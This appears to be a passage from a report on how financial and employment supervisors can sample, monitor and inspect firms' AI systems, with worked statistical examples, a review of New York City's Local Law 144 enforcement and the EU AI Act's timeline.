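Suppose one of the chosen systems decided 100,000 loan applications last year. If the inspector checks 59 of those decisions at random and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that the overall fault rate is below 5%.

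That still allows for thousands of wrong decisions, and they may not be spread evenly. Suppose the model handles pension income badly and wrongly refuses all 1,000 applicants who live on a pension, 1% of the total. The chance that a sample of 59 contains none of them is:

0.99^59 ≈ 0.55

The inspector therefore has a 55% chance of seeing no pensioner. A clean result would be correct that the overall fault rate is below 5%, since it is 1%, but the model would have refused every pensioner who applied. The chance of drawing two or more pensioners is 12%, so a sample that includes any will usually include just one, and the lender could call that refusal an isolated mistake.

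A bigger random sample would solve this, but the inspector would have to read many more files: 299 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one pensioner, and about 5,900 to see 59 of them. The inspector can instead divide the applications into strata and draw 59 files from the pensioners and 59 from everyone else, which makes only 118 files to read. If the pensioners' files are all clean, the fault rate among them is below 5% too.

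The inspector has to keep the two results apart or weight them properly. If six of the 59 pensioners were wrongly refused and nobody else was, the fault rate is about 10% for pensioners and 0.1% overall. Pooling the files without weighting would give 5%, which is far too low for pensioners and far too high for applicants in general.

Dividing the sample in proportion to the size of each group wouldn't help, because only one of the 59 files would be a pensioner's. In the OCC's example of 31 loans from three channels, the only two faults are among the five loans from the smallest channel. Five loans are too few to support a conclusion about that channel, so the OCC suggests that examiners might take a new sample from it.

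Stratifying works only for groups that the inspector thinks of and the lender has recorded. It also takes a lot of work when there are many groups, since 59 files for each of 20 groups would be 1,180 files.

### Running test cases through the model

Inspectors can also create their own cases to test software. An inspector could ask the lender to take 1,000 past applications from employees, replace each salary with a pension of the same amount, and run both versions through the model. A computer can compare the results, so the inspector needs to look only at pairs with different outcomes. If the change alters the outcome for even 1% of such applicants, a sample of 1,000 pairs will almost certainly include at least one of them.

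A difference isn't always a fault, because a lender may have a good reason to treat temporary income differently from permanent income. Someone has to judge whether that reason justifies the refusal. The lender might also run the tests on a tidier copy of the model than the one it uses for customers. To check this, the inspector can include some applications that the live system has already decided and see whether the copy makes the same decisions.

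Test cases also miss anything that goes wrong outside the model. If a branch employee types in the wrong income, or staff routinely overrule the model's approvals for certain applicants, only real files will show it. An inspector with time for 118 files and 1,000 test pairs will learn more from using both than from doubling either.

Inspectors need to test generative AI repeatedly because it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives customers the wrong cancellation deadline one time in 20. An inspector who asks it once has a 5% chance of seeing the error, but asking 59 times raises the chance to 95%.

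### APRA's criticism of sample-based checks

In its April 2026 letter, APRA criticised firms for relying on sample-based checks made at a single point in time, which it considered "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few of the firms it reviewed had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly detect bias, failing controls or drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change).

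This criticism combines a problem of sampling with a problem of time. A sample can miss a rare fault that exists today, but a larger or better-designed sample can catch it. Neither a sample nor a check of every decision made so far can detect a fault that starts tomorrow.

Suppose the lender updates its credit model on 1 July, and the new version wrongly refuses one applicant in ten. Reading all 8,000 or so decisions from June would not reveal the error, but an inspector who read five random decisions every month would have a 41% chance of seeing a wrong refusal by the end of July and a 79% chance by the end of September. Sampling throughout the year can therefore detect a change, but slowly. By the end of September, the lender would have wrongly refused about 2,500 people.

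APRA is therefore right about models that change, and right to include models that nobody has touched, because customers and the economy change around them. Its point about probabilistic models is weaker. As the chatbot example shows, sampling is the normal way to measure something that varies at random, provided the sample is large enough.

APRA also criticised firms' reliance on these methods, but it did not tell them to stop sampling. It expects continuous monitoring that is proportionate to how critical the use case is. Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter*, a law firm's commentary, goes further, describing systems that require continuous monitoring, "not periodic sample-based review". A firm that took this literally might wrongly stop reading files.

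### What monitoring adds and what it costs

Continuous monitoring would catch the July update much sooner. If the lender normally approves 60% of applicants, the update would lower that rate to about 50%. With around 1,900 applications a week, chance alone rarely moves the rate by more than two or three percentage points, so an automatic count would show the drop within a week.

But monitoring only the overall approval rate can miss a fault that affects a small group. If the update had instead refused every pensioner, the overall rate would have fallen by only 0.6 points, too little to notice. To spot the fault, the lender would have to count pensioners separately. It would then see about 19 pensioners refused in a week, when it would normally have approved about 11 of them.

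Full-population testing applies an automatic check to every decision instead of a sample. Software could check all 100,000 applications and flag every refused applicant who met the lender's written criteria, or every decision without a required human review. This removes sampling error, but not errors in the check itself. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can test every item and still miss a serious misstatement. For example, if an employee typed in the wrong income, the software will use the same wrong figure and won't flag the refusal. Someone has to compare the application with the payslip to find the mistake.

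False alarms often create the most work. If a model decides 100,000 loan applications a year and the check wrongly flags 1% of the sound decisions, staff will have about 1,000 false alerts to clear. At 20 minutes each, that would take one person about nine weeks, compared with 20 hours to read a sample of 59 files. The firm also has to build the system, keep its data in order and update the checks whenever the model changes. All this is easily worth it for the loan model. For a tool that summarises meetings, reading a few dozen summaries every quarter would probably be enough.

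### What the supervisor still has to sample

A supervisor with 400 firms can't watch every firm's monitoring systems, so inspectors need to sample the monitoring too. They could pick 20 of a firm's alerts from last year at random and trace what happened after each. If staff closed all 20 within a minute and changed nothing, the monitoring has little practical effect.

Inspectors should also draw decisions that raised no alert and compare them with the original documents, because any faults that the firm's checks can't recognise will be among these decisions. Before drawing the sample, they should check that the log is complete, for example by picking refusal letters from the firm's outgoing mail and looking for the matching entries.

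An inspection result can also go out of date. When GAO's auditors test an account in June but have to report on it as of the end of September, they do further tests to cover the months in between, and they can't simply accept management's word that the controls stayed the same. An inspector could similarly record an AI model's version number and ask the firm to report any change to the model or its data sources. A few months later, the inspector could check which version is live and draw another 22 decisions. If the firm has replaced the model, the earlier clean result doesn't cover the new one, and the inspector has to start again with a full sample.

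## Complaints, public disclosures and tests from outside the firm

Almost everything an inspector reads at a firm, from the AI inventory to the decision logs, comes from the firm. Supervisors can also use evidence that doesn't depend on the firm's cooperation: complaints, notices that firms must publish by law, scans of websites, and tests by people posing as customers. Gathering this evidence takes little time per firm, and a firm can't easily make it look better before a visit. But outsiders see only the AI they come into contact with, and they often don't recognise it as AI.

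The best-documented attempt to supervise AI from outside is in hiring, not finance. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates automated employment decision tools, software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, an employer that uses one has had to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's commentary, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

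The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply.

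The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one has to publish anything, and outsiders can't see how much weight each gives the output.

### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites, and recorded anything that looked relevant. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed.

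| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports found | Notices to candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The 391 employers were a random sample from a list of 511, most of which had hired Cornell graduates or were popular with interns. Wright and colleagues also added employers from an earlier pilot, which had found 14 employers with published reports. If all 14 stayed on the list, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them. The 5% of employers with an audit report is therefore probably too high for employers of this kind in general.

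It is still not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. If 20 did, 18 reports would mean that 90% had published. If 200 did, it would be 9%. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is out of scope.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
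- It has had the audit done but is withholding the results.
- It notifies candidates by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

From outside, an employer that has no tool, and so has broken no rule, looks the same as one that is breaking the rules by hiding its results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which the researchers had no power to check. Two supplied audit reports that the search had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

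A financial supervisor could avoid much of this problem by requiring a statement from every licensed firm, as with the questionnaires described earlier. Failing to file one would then itself be a breach, and an inspector could disprove a false "none". The statements should also go into one public register. New York has no such register, so the students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 web pages per employer, often without success.

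### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. The gap is suspicious, but it doesn't show that all the other companies broke the law, because much of that software may only store applications or schedule interviews.

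Employers may be publishing mainly their favorable reports. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Its reasons are unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool. But employers have a clear motive to withhold bad results, which could help a rejected applicant sue.

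A published ratio can also make a tool look fairer than it is if many applicants haven't stated their sex or race. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 men, of whom the tool advanced 500, and 1,000 women, of whom it advanced 420. The impact ratio is 0.84. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 40 of them. If all 200 were women, the rate for women falls to 460 out of 1,200 and the ratio to 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often hide a ratio below 0.8. A supervisor reading these audits should check how many people were left out before looking at the ratio.

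Documents on websites also disappear. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit by posting the new one at the same address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it vanished before they had saved a proper copy. A supervisor that scans firms' websites should archive each page, since changes can be informative. For example, if a lender deletes its promise that a person reviews every refusal, the supervisor should ask why.

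A scan of this kind is feasible. At 30 minutes per firm, one person could search the websites of 400 firms in 200 hours, or about five weeks. Checking the results takes longer than might be expected, because most finds are false alarms. Only 31% of the documents that the students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. Others were privacy notices, diversity statements or financial audits.

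### The city's review of 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's department had examined 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a consultancy's account by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

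The department's review had low sensitivity. If all 17 potential problems were real and included the one it had found, it detected about 6% of them. If a full investigation would confirm only five, including that one, it detected 20%. Both figures may be too high, because the auditors may have missed problems too. The percentages are of problems, not companies, and one company can have several. Sensitivity was low partly because the department didn't use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, which had the expertise.

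The selection of the 32 companies introduced a separate error. They came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published audits, so a company that used a hiring tool and published nothing had no chance of being selected. The Comptroller's more careful review of the same 32 companies couldn't correct this, although the auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that the law might cover.

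The two errors need different remedies. Better training would help the department find more problems at companies that publish audits, but only a better list would let it check the companies that don't.

In its reply, the department said it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check annual audits more thoroughly, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding offenders without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

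The reply offers little reassurance, because the department would have had little evidence of widespread non-compliance even if most employers were breaking the law. It had reviewed companies that had at least tried to comply, and had missed most of the potential problems there. Limited resources are a better argument, since a full investigation of a hiring tool takes time. But the department could have done a smaller check with little effort, by writing to 50 randomly chosen employers that had published nothing and asking each which software it uses to rank applicants and how much the ranking counts.

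It is less clear whether the department could have insisted on answers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's commentary, the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. A financial supervisor reviewing firms' use of AI can normally get answers more easily, because it licenses the firms and can demand documents from any of them.

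The department may now be better equipped. WilmerHale reports that it has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the commissioner's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. An analytics team could, for example, match job advertisements against software vendors' client lists to find employers that seem to use a ranking tool but have published nothing.

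### Complaints that never arrive

The Comptroller's auditors also tested the complaint system by posing as members of the public and calling 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, and the system didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

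Neither account gives the number of calls, so we can't tell how precise the figure is. Three lost calls out of four would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%, and 75 out of 100 with a rate from 65% to 83%. Even three lost calls would show that having few complaints was poor evidence that employers were behaving well.

Some complaints are misrouted, but others are never made, because people don't realise that software harmed them or don't call the supervisor. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 1,000 people. One in ten suspects that software was to blame, one in 20 of those phones the supervisor, and a quarter of the calls are routed correctly. The supervisor hears from one person. Now suppose a chatbot misinforms 1,000 customers about a fee, and 800 notice when the bill arrives. At the same rates of calling and misrouting, the supervisor hears from ten. The chatbot would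 look ten times worse even though the wrongful refusals may be far more harmful.

For this reason, a supervisor shouldn't compare raw complaint numbers between different uses of AI. Nor should it compare them between firms of different sizes. A bank with a million customers and 200 complaints has one complaint per 5,000 customers, while a lender with 5,000 customers and five complaints has one per 1,000. The lender's rate is five times as high, but with only five complaints, the difference could be due to chance.

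Complaints are most useful for the details they contain. A single letter from an employee saying that nobody has looked at the fraud model's alerts since March can justify an inspection. Customers' complaints rarely mention AI, so the staff who receive them should record what was decided, how quickly, and what reason the firm gave. If five pensioners each complain that a lender refused them a loan within seconds, an inspector can check that pattern in the lender's files, even if none of them knows that a model was involved.

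A supervisor can also run the Comptroller's test on its own complaint line. Colleagues could make twenty calls about invented but realistic problems in a day or two. If 15 are mishandled, fixing the line will probably reveal more weak firms than refining a risk score that counts complaints.

### Test customers and matched applications

The same technique works on firms. A test customer behaves like an ordinary one and records what happens, so the supervisor sees the service the public gets rather than a demonstration. Chatbots are the easiest to test this way. A supervisor could put the same 20 questions about fees, complaints and cancellation to every public chatbot in an industry and compare the answers with each firm's written terms. Testing 100 chatbots would produce 2,000 answers, but software could ask the questions and pick out the doubtful answers for a person to read.

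Testers can look for unfair treatment by sending matched applications, which are identical except for one characteristic. For example, two applicants for insurance might have the same history and live in similar homes, but have names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. If only one gets an offer, the name may be the reason, but the difference could also be due to chance or a change to the model between the two applications.

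The analysis therefore focuses on the pairs with different outcomes. Suppose a supervisor sends 50 pairs to one lender. In 42 pairs both applicants get the same answer, and in eight only one is accepted. If the characteristic made no difference, each of the eight would be equally likely to favour either applicant. The chance that all eight would favour the same group is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%, so that result would be strong evidence of unequal treatment. A split of six to two or worse would occur by chance 29% of the time, so it would be very weak evidence.

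Most firms would produce too few differing pairs to support a reliable conclusion. Pooling pairs from many lenders could show that the industry treats one group worse, but it wouldn't identify the lenders responsible. Sending 50 pairs to each of 400 lenders would take 40,000 applications. Loan applications are also harder to invent than questions for a chatbot, because lenders check identities and credit records. A run of applications can also change how a model scores the applicant. The supervisor may need legal authority to use invented details.

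Inspectors can run many more comparisons inside the firm, using the test pairs described earlier, but an outside test also covers the rest of the service, such as a web form that crashes for people without a mobile phone. Outside tests are best for choosing which firms to inspect, and inside tests for finding the cause of a problem.

### Tracking the tools that AI agents use

Some traces of AI appear in public before any customer encounters it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, studies the tools that developers publish for AI agents. A language model can draft a payment instruction, but it needs a tool to send the money. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Developers package the tools in small programs called servers, which they often publish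 on code-sharing sites.

Stein searched two such sites for servers and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates and entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help an agent reason, and those that act, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81% of the time.

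Tools that take actions rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though they made up only 36% of the tools published. The number of servers that can carry out payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These payment figures came from a trial with Britain's financial authorities. The work was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, according to *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper.

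The download figures are rougher than the counts of published tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool in it. A download doesn't show that anyone used the tool. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so a mistake in classifying one popular server could shift the trend noticeably.

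The larger limitation for a supervisor looking for weak firms is that the data don't identify users. Some records show the country a download came from, but not whether the person worked for a bank, a university or a games studio. Firms can also keep private copies of a tool or build their own, and neither would appear in the data. A bank could give an agent access to its payment system without leaving any public trace, and a student's experiment could add to the count. The data show what developers are building and trying out, but not which firms rely on these tools or how well they control them.

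Newly published tools show early what AI agents can do. An unofficial tool that let agents manage a Google calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same function into their chatbots in April and August 2025. Stein finds that surveys and interviews identify users much more precisely but can lag by months or a year. A supervisor that saw payment tools multiply in early 2025 could have used its next questionnaire to ask firms whether any of their software agents could move money without a person approving each payment. It could then have used the answers to decide which firms to ask for a demonstration.

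This early warning may weaken as general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser, become more common. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50% over the period. An agent with a browser can log in to a bank's website and make the same payment as a payment tool, whose purpose is clear from the download, but the download record will show only that someone installed a browser tool.

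## Whether the methods scale to AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from banks, tax returns and workplaces. Bank supervisors have a complete list of banks and accounts in a common format, and bank failures become public. Supervisors of AI have no agreed measure of failure, and outside finance they often have no list of firms. The systems they inspect also change between visits, and many firms use models from the same few suppliers.

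### No agreed outcome to predict

To build a risk score from data, a supervisor needs past cases in which it knows what went wrong. Cole and Gunther had bank failures, the IRS has audited tax returns and OSHA has injury records. For AI practice, the obvious candidates are incident reports and inspectors' findings, but both have serious faults.

Firms can report only the incidents they notice. Suppose one insurer's chatbot makes ten serious errors a year and staff catch nine of them, while another's makes 40 and staff catch four. A score trained on reported incidents would rank the first insurer as riskier.

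Inspectors' findings are better evidence, but they accumulate slowly and come mostly from firms that already looked risky. Cole and Gunther estimated that a model needs 50 to 100 failures. A supervisor that finds seven weak firms a year would need about seven years to reach 50, and by then the oldest cases would involve systems that firms had long since replaced. Seven such supervisors could pool about 50 cases in a year if their inspectors applied the same standard, but American bank examiners applied different standards even when they used a common rating scale.

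Until such data exist, a score has to rest on judgement. Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC working group that a system needs stronger governance if its decisions matter more, it can do more on its own, the company can't explain its results, it can change quickly, or the company depends on a third party for it. A questionnaire could cover all five factors. But the factors indicate how strong a firm's controls need to be, so the supervisor still has to find out how strong the controls are. The factors have no track record, and the English hospital score failed even though its indicators seemed just as sensible.

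Supervisors can test some of these judgements as they inspect firms. Imsirovic was most concerned about companies that are new to AI and haven't had time to develop controls. If inspectors record the year each firm first used AI in decisions about customers, the supervisor can check after a few dozen visits whether newcomers do worse.

### Firms on no supervisor's list

A financial supervisor can draw its sample from the licence register. But employers don't need a licence to rank job applicants with software, so their supervisor first has to find out which ones do it. If 2% of a country's 100,000 registered companies used such software and 5% of those users had weak controls, 30 visits a year to randomly chosen companies would reach 0.6 users on average. The supervisor would find a user with weak controls about once every 33 years.

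The European Union's AI Act will create a register that mainly covers suppliers. *Article 49*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to register most high-risk systems before selling them or putting them into service. High-risk uses include credit scoring and hiring. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Public bodies must also register the high-risk systems they use, but private firms that only use a system don't have to. The database will therefore list a supplier's credit model once, however many lenders use it, and won't name those lenders. A lender that builds its own credit model counts as a provider and will appear.

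The register will help authorities choose what to examine, because a provider whose system falls in a high-risk area must register it even if the provider concludes that the system isn't high-risk. Authorities will be able to draw a random sample from these claimed exemptions. Most of the register will be public and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*.

Authorities can trace AI users through their suppliers by using the EU's general rules on product inspections, which the AI Act extends to AI. Under these rules, authorities can demand details of a supplier's distribution network where these are relevant to compliance (European Union, 2024). A supplier's customer list would make sampling manageable by narrowing the pool from 100,000 companies to a few hundred.

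The same rules allow unannounced inspections, investigations on the authority's own initiative, and test purchases under a cover identity. The European Commission's *Article 74* adds that authorities may inspect and make test purchases remotely. Providers of high-risk systems must give them full access to documentation and to training and testing data. Authorities can get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The rules don't require a complaint or prior suspicion before an inspection, so random visits seem possible if they are proportionate. The financial supervisor, which already has its licence register, is normally the authority for high-risk AI that financial firms use in their financial services.

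### What EU inspectors can enforce in December 2026

Authorities have received these market surveillance powers before most of the duties they are supposed to enforce take effect. The powers date from 2 August 2026, according to *Article 74* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

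| Applies from | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; measures to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
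| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Inspectors can already check whether a bank's chatbot tells customers they are talking to AI, but they can't yet hold the bank's credit model to the Act's rules on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Meanwhile, financial supervisors can use existing banking, insurance and consumer law, an option many other AI authorities lack.

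Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. If a provider put a system on the market before December 2027, the duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. A lender could buy a copy in 2029 of a credit model first sold in 2026, and that copy would still be exempt if the design hadn't changed. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid redesigning an ageing model, even as customers' circumstances change.

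It is also unclear when providers have to start registering. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in Section 5, so read literally, the duty already applies. But Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, so few providers are likely to register before December 2027.

Many countries were also slow to appoint authorities. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By mid-June, nine states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires and six had designated none, by artificialintelligenceact.eu's count. In August, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026).

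Official lists probably make the delay look worse than it is. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, searched national laws and found 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, including authorities that the Commission's portals didn't yet show. Two thirds of the countries had divided the work among existing regulators. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts far more, presumably because it includes product-safety offices that may never inspect an AI system.

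### How soon a finding goes stale

Suppose each of a firm's AI systems changes substantially once every two years on average, and the changes come at random. The chance that a system is still the same t years after an inspection is:

P(unchanged) = e^(−t/2)

That is 61% after one year and 22% after three. The firm will also have added systems. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the typical firm had nine use cases and expected 21 within three years, or about four more each year. The table assumes that inspectors examined all nine at the start.

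| Years since the inspection | Use cases the firm now has | Inspected use cases still unchanged | Share of current use cases that the inspection still describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 5.5 | 42% |
| 2 | 17 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 3 | 21 | 2.0 | 10% |

The share falls below half after about ten months. A supervisor that makes 30 inspections a year needs more than 13 years to visit 400 firms once, so it would have up-to-date information on very few of them at any time.

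The rate of change is an assumption, and a stale finding may still be right, because a new version of a model may work just as well as the old one. Findings about how a firm manages change also last longer than findings about a particular model. An inspector could ask for the firm's last five model updates and check whether anyone tested them before they affected customers. If nobody tested four of the five, the firm will probably still have a testing problem after the next update.

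A firm can also change its risks without changing its model. Imsirovic described a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI models ten times the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks. Their performance improved by 59% without retraining. In a bank, wider permissions or a new connection to the payment system could have a similar effect. Inspectors who record a model's version number should also record what data and tools it can use and what it can do without approval.

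### Shared suppliers

Many firms' AI comes from the same few companies. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 63% of the financial firms it surveyed had built internal workflows on outside foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's models were the most popular, used by 76% of firms, and the top three cloud providers served more than 80%.

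When firms share a supplier, inspecting one of them reveals something about the others. Suppose a supervisor picks three suppliers and inspects ten customers of each. If the correlation between customers of the same supplier is 0.5, the design effect described earlier is:

1 + (b − 1)ρ = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The 30 inspections then provide as much information as about 5.5 independent ones (30/5.5). If all 30 are clean, the upper limit on the share of weak firms is about 42%, compared with 9.5% for 30 independent firms. Spreading the visits over more suppliers would lower that limit considerably.

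| Suppliers chosen | Customers inspected per supplier | Equivalent number of independent firms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 |

This loss occurs because the supervisor chose suppliers first. If it draws 30 firms at random from the whole licence register, the usual limit still holds for the firms on the register, even if many share a supplier. The figure of 0.5 is only an assumption. The correlation may be close to zero if customers of one supplier have nothing else in common. A supervisor could estimate it after a few rounds of inspections.

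A shared supplier can also put the findings from a sound sample out of date overnight. Suppose 100 of the 400 firms use the same credit model, and 60 of those use updates without testing them first. If the supplier sends out a faulty update on Monday, those 60 lenders could be refusing the wrong applicants by Tuesday, although none of them has changed anything itself.

The supervisor should examine the supplier once if many firms use the same version of a model in much the same way and the suspected fault is in the model. Suppose an inspection takes 40 staff-days, 15 of which go on testing the model. If ten of the inspected firms use the same model, testing that model once saves 135 days, enough for three more inspections. The supplier can also answer questions that its customers can't, such as what data it used for training.

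However, tests at the supplier can't show how each firm uses the model. One lender might refuse applicants who score below 40 and have an employee review those between 40 and 60. Another lender using the same model might automatically refuse everyone below 60, so no one would review its borderline applicants. Imsirovic made a similar point about insurers, which can use the same tool with similar controls and still face very different risks because of how they fit it into their work.

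Inspectors should therefore check which customers the model affects at each firm, who can overrule it, and what happens when the supplier changes it. APRA found little evidence that firms' contracts dealt specifically with audit rights, model updates or notice of incidents. A firm whose contract doesn't cover updates may learn of one only when its customers complain. In the example, the 40 of 100 lenders that test updates could have caught the fault before it affected anyone.

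Firms may also disagree with regulators about who is responsible for AI. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, but only 18% of firms and 16% of AI suppliers did. If the supervisor examined only suppliers, more firms might conclude that they didn't have to check the AI themselves.

Not every supervisor can examine a supplier. APRA said in April that it planned to include AI suppliers in its programme. In the EU, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained powers in August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. A national authority that suspects a fault in such a system has to ask the AI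 Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The national authority still supervises the bank that bought the system, so it can check the bank's controls in the meantime.

### A year's programme on 2,000 staff-days

Suppose the supervisor of 400 firms, 20 of them weak, has 2,000 staff-days a year for AI. That is ten specialists working 200 days each, about half the number the German government estimated for BaFin.

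| Step | Firms | Staff-days per firm | Total staff-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Desk review | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| On-site inspection | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| All | | | 2,000 |

Forty staff-days is four people working for two weeks. In the earlier example of sampling inside a firm, one person took about three weeks to read 368 files. The same reading here would leave 25 staff-days for interviews, tests and the report.

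The supervisor uses the questionnaires to choose 80 firms for desk review. These include 12 of the weak firms, whereas a random 80 would include four on average. From the desk reviews, the supervisor picks 22 firms to inspect, including nine of the 12. If inspections detect a weakness 80% of the time, it finds about seven of the nine. It draws the other eight inspections at random from the remaining 378 firms, and these add 0.2 on average. The 30 inspections together find an average of 7.4 weak firms, compared with 1.2 if all 30 were random.

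That comparison is too generous, because questionnaires and desk reviews take 800 staff-days. A supervisor that skipped both could make 50 random inspections and find two weak firms, so the programme has to find more than two to do better than random inspection.

| Weak firms among the 22 targeted | Weak firms found by all 30 inspections |
|---|---|
| 9 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 2.1 | 2.0 |
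| 1.1 (chance) | 1.2 |

The advantage disappears when the targeted group contains only about two weak firms, roughly twice as many as a random group of the same size would contain on average. Screening can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still be worth the time, but it has to be more accurate than the hospital score.

The desk reviews are worth doing in this example. If the supervisor dropped them, it could make 40 inspections, with 32 drawn from the 80 firms that the questionnaires flagged and eight at random, but it would find about four weak firms instead of seven.

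The eight random inspections provide much less information. They would find no weak firms in about five years out of six. Even if inspections were perfect, eight clean visits would show only that fewer than 31% of the untargeted firms are weak. That could mean as many as 117 weak firms, when the true number is 11. If inspections detected only 80% of weak firms, the limit would rise to 39%, so the supervisor shouldn't present these visits as an annual estimate of how many firms are weak.

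Even a successful programme may not reduce the number of weak firms. If 2% of the 380 sound firms become weak each year, seven or eight new weak firms will replace those the inspectors found.

### Supervisors that use AI themselves

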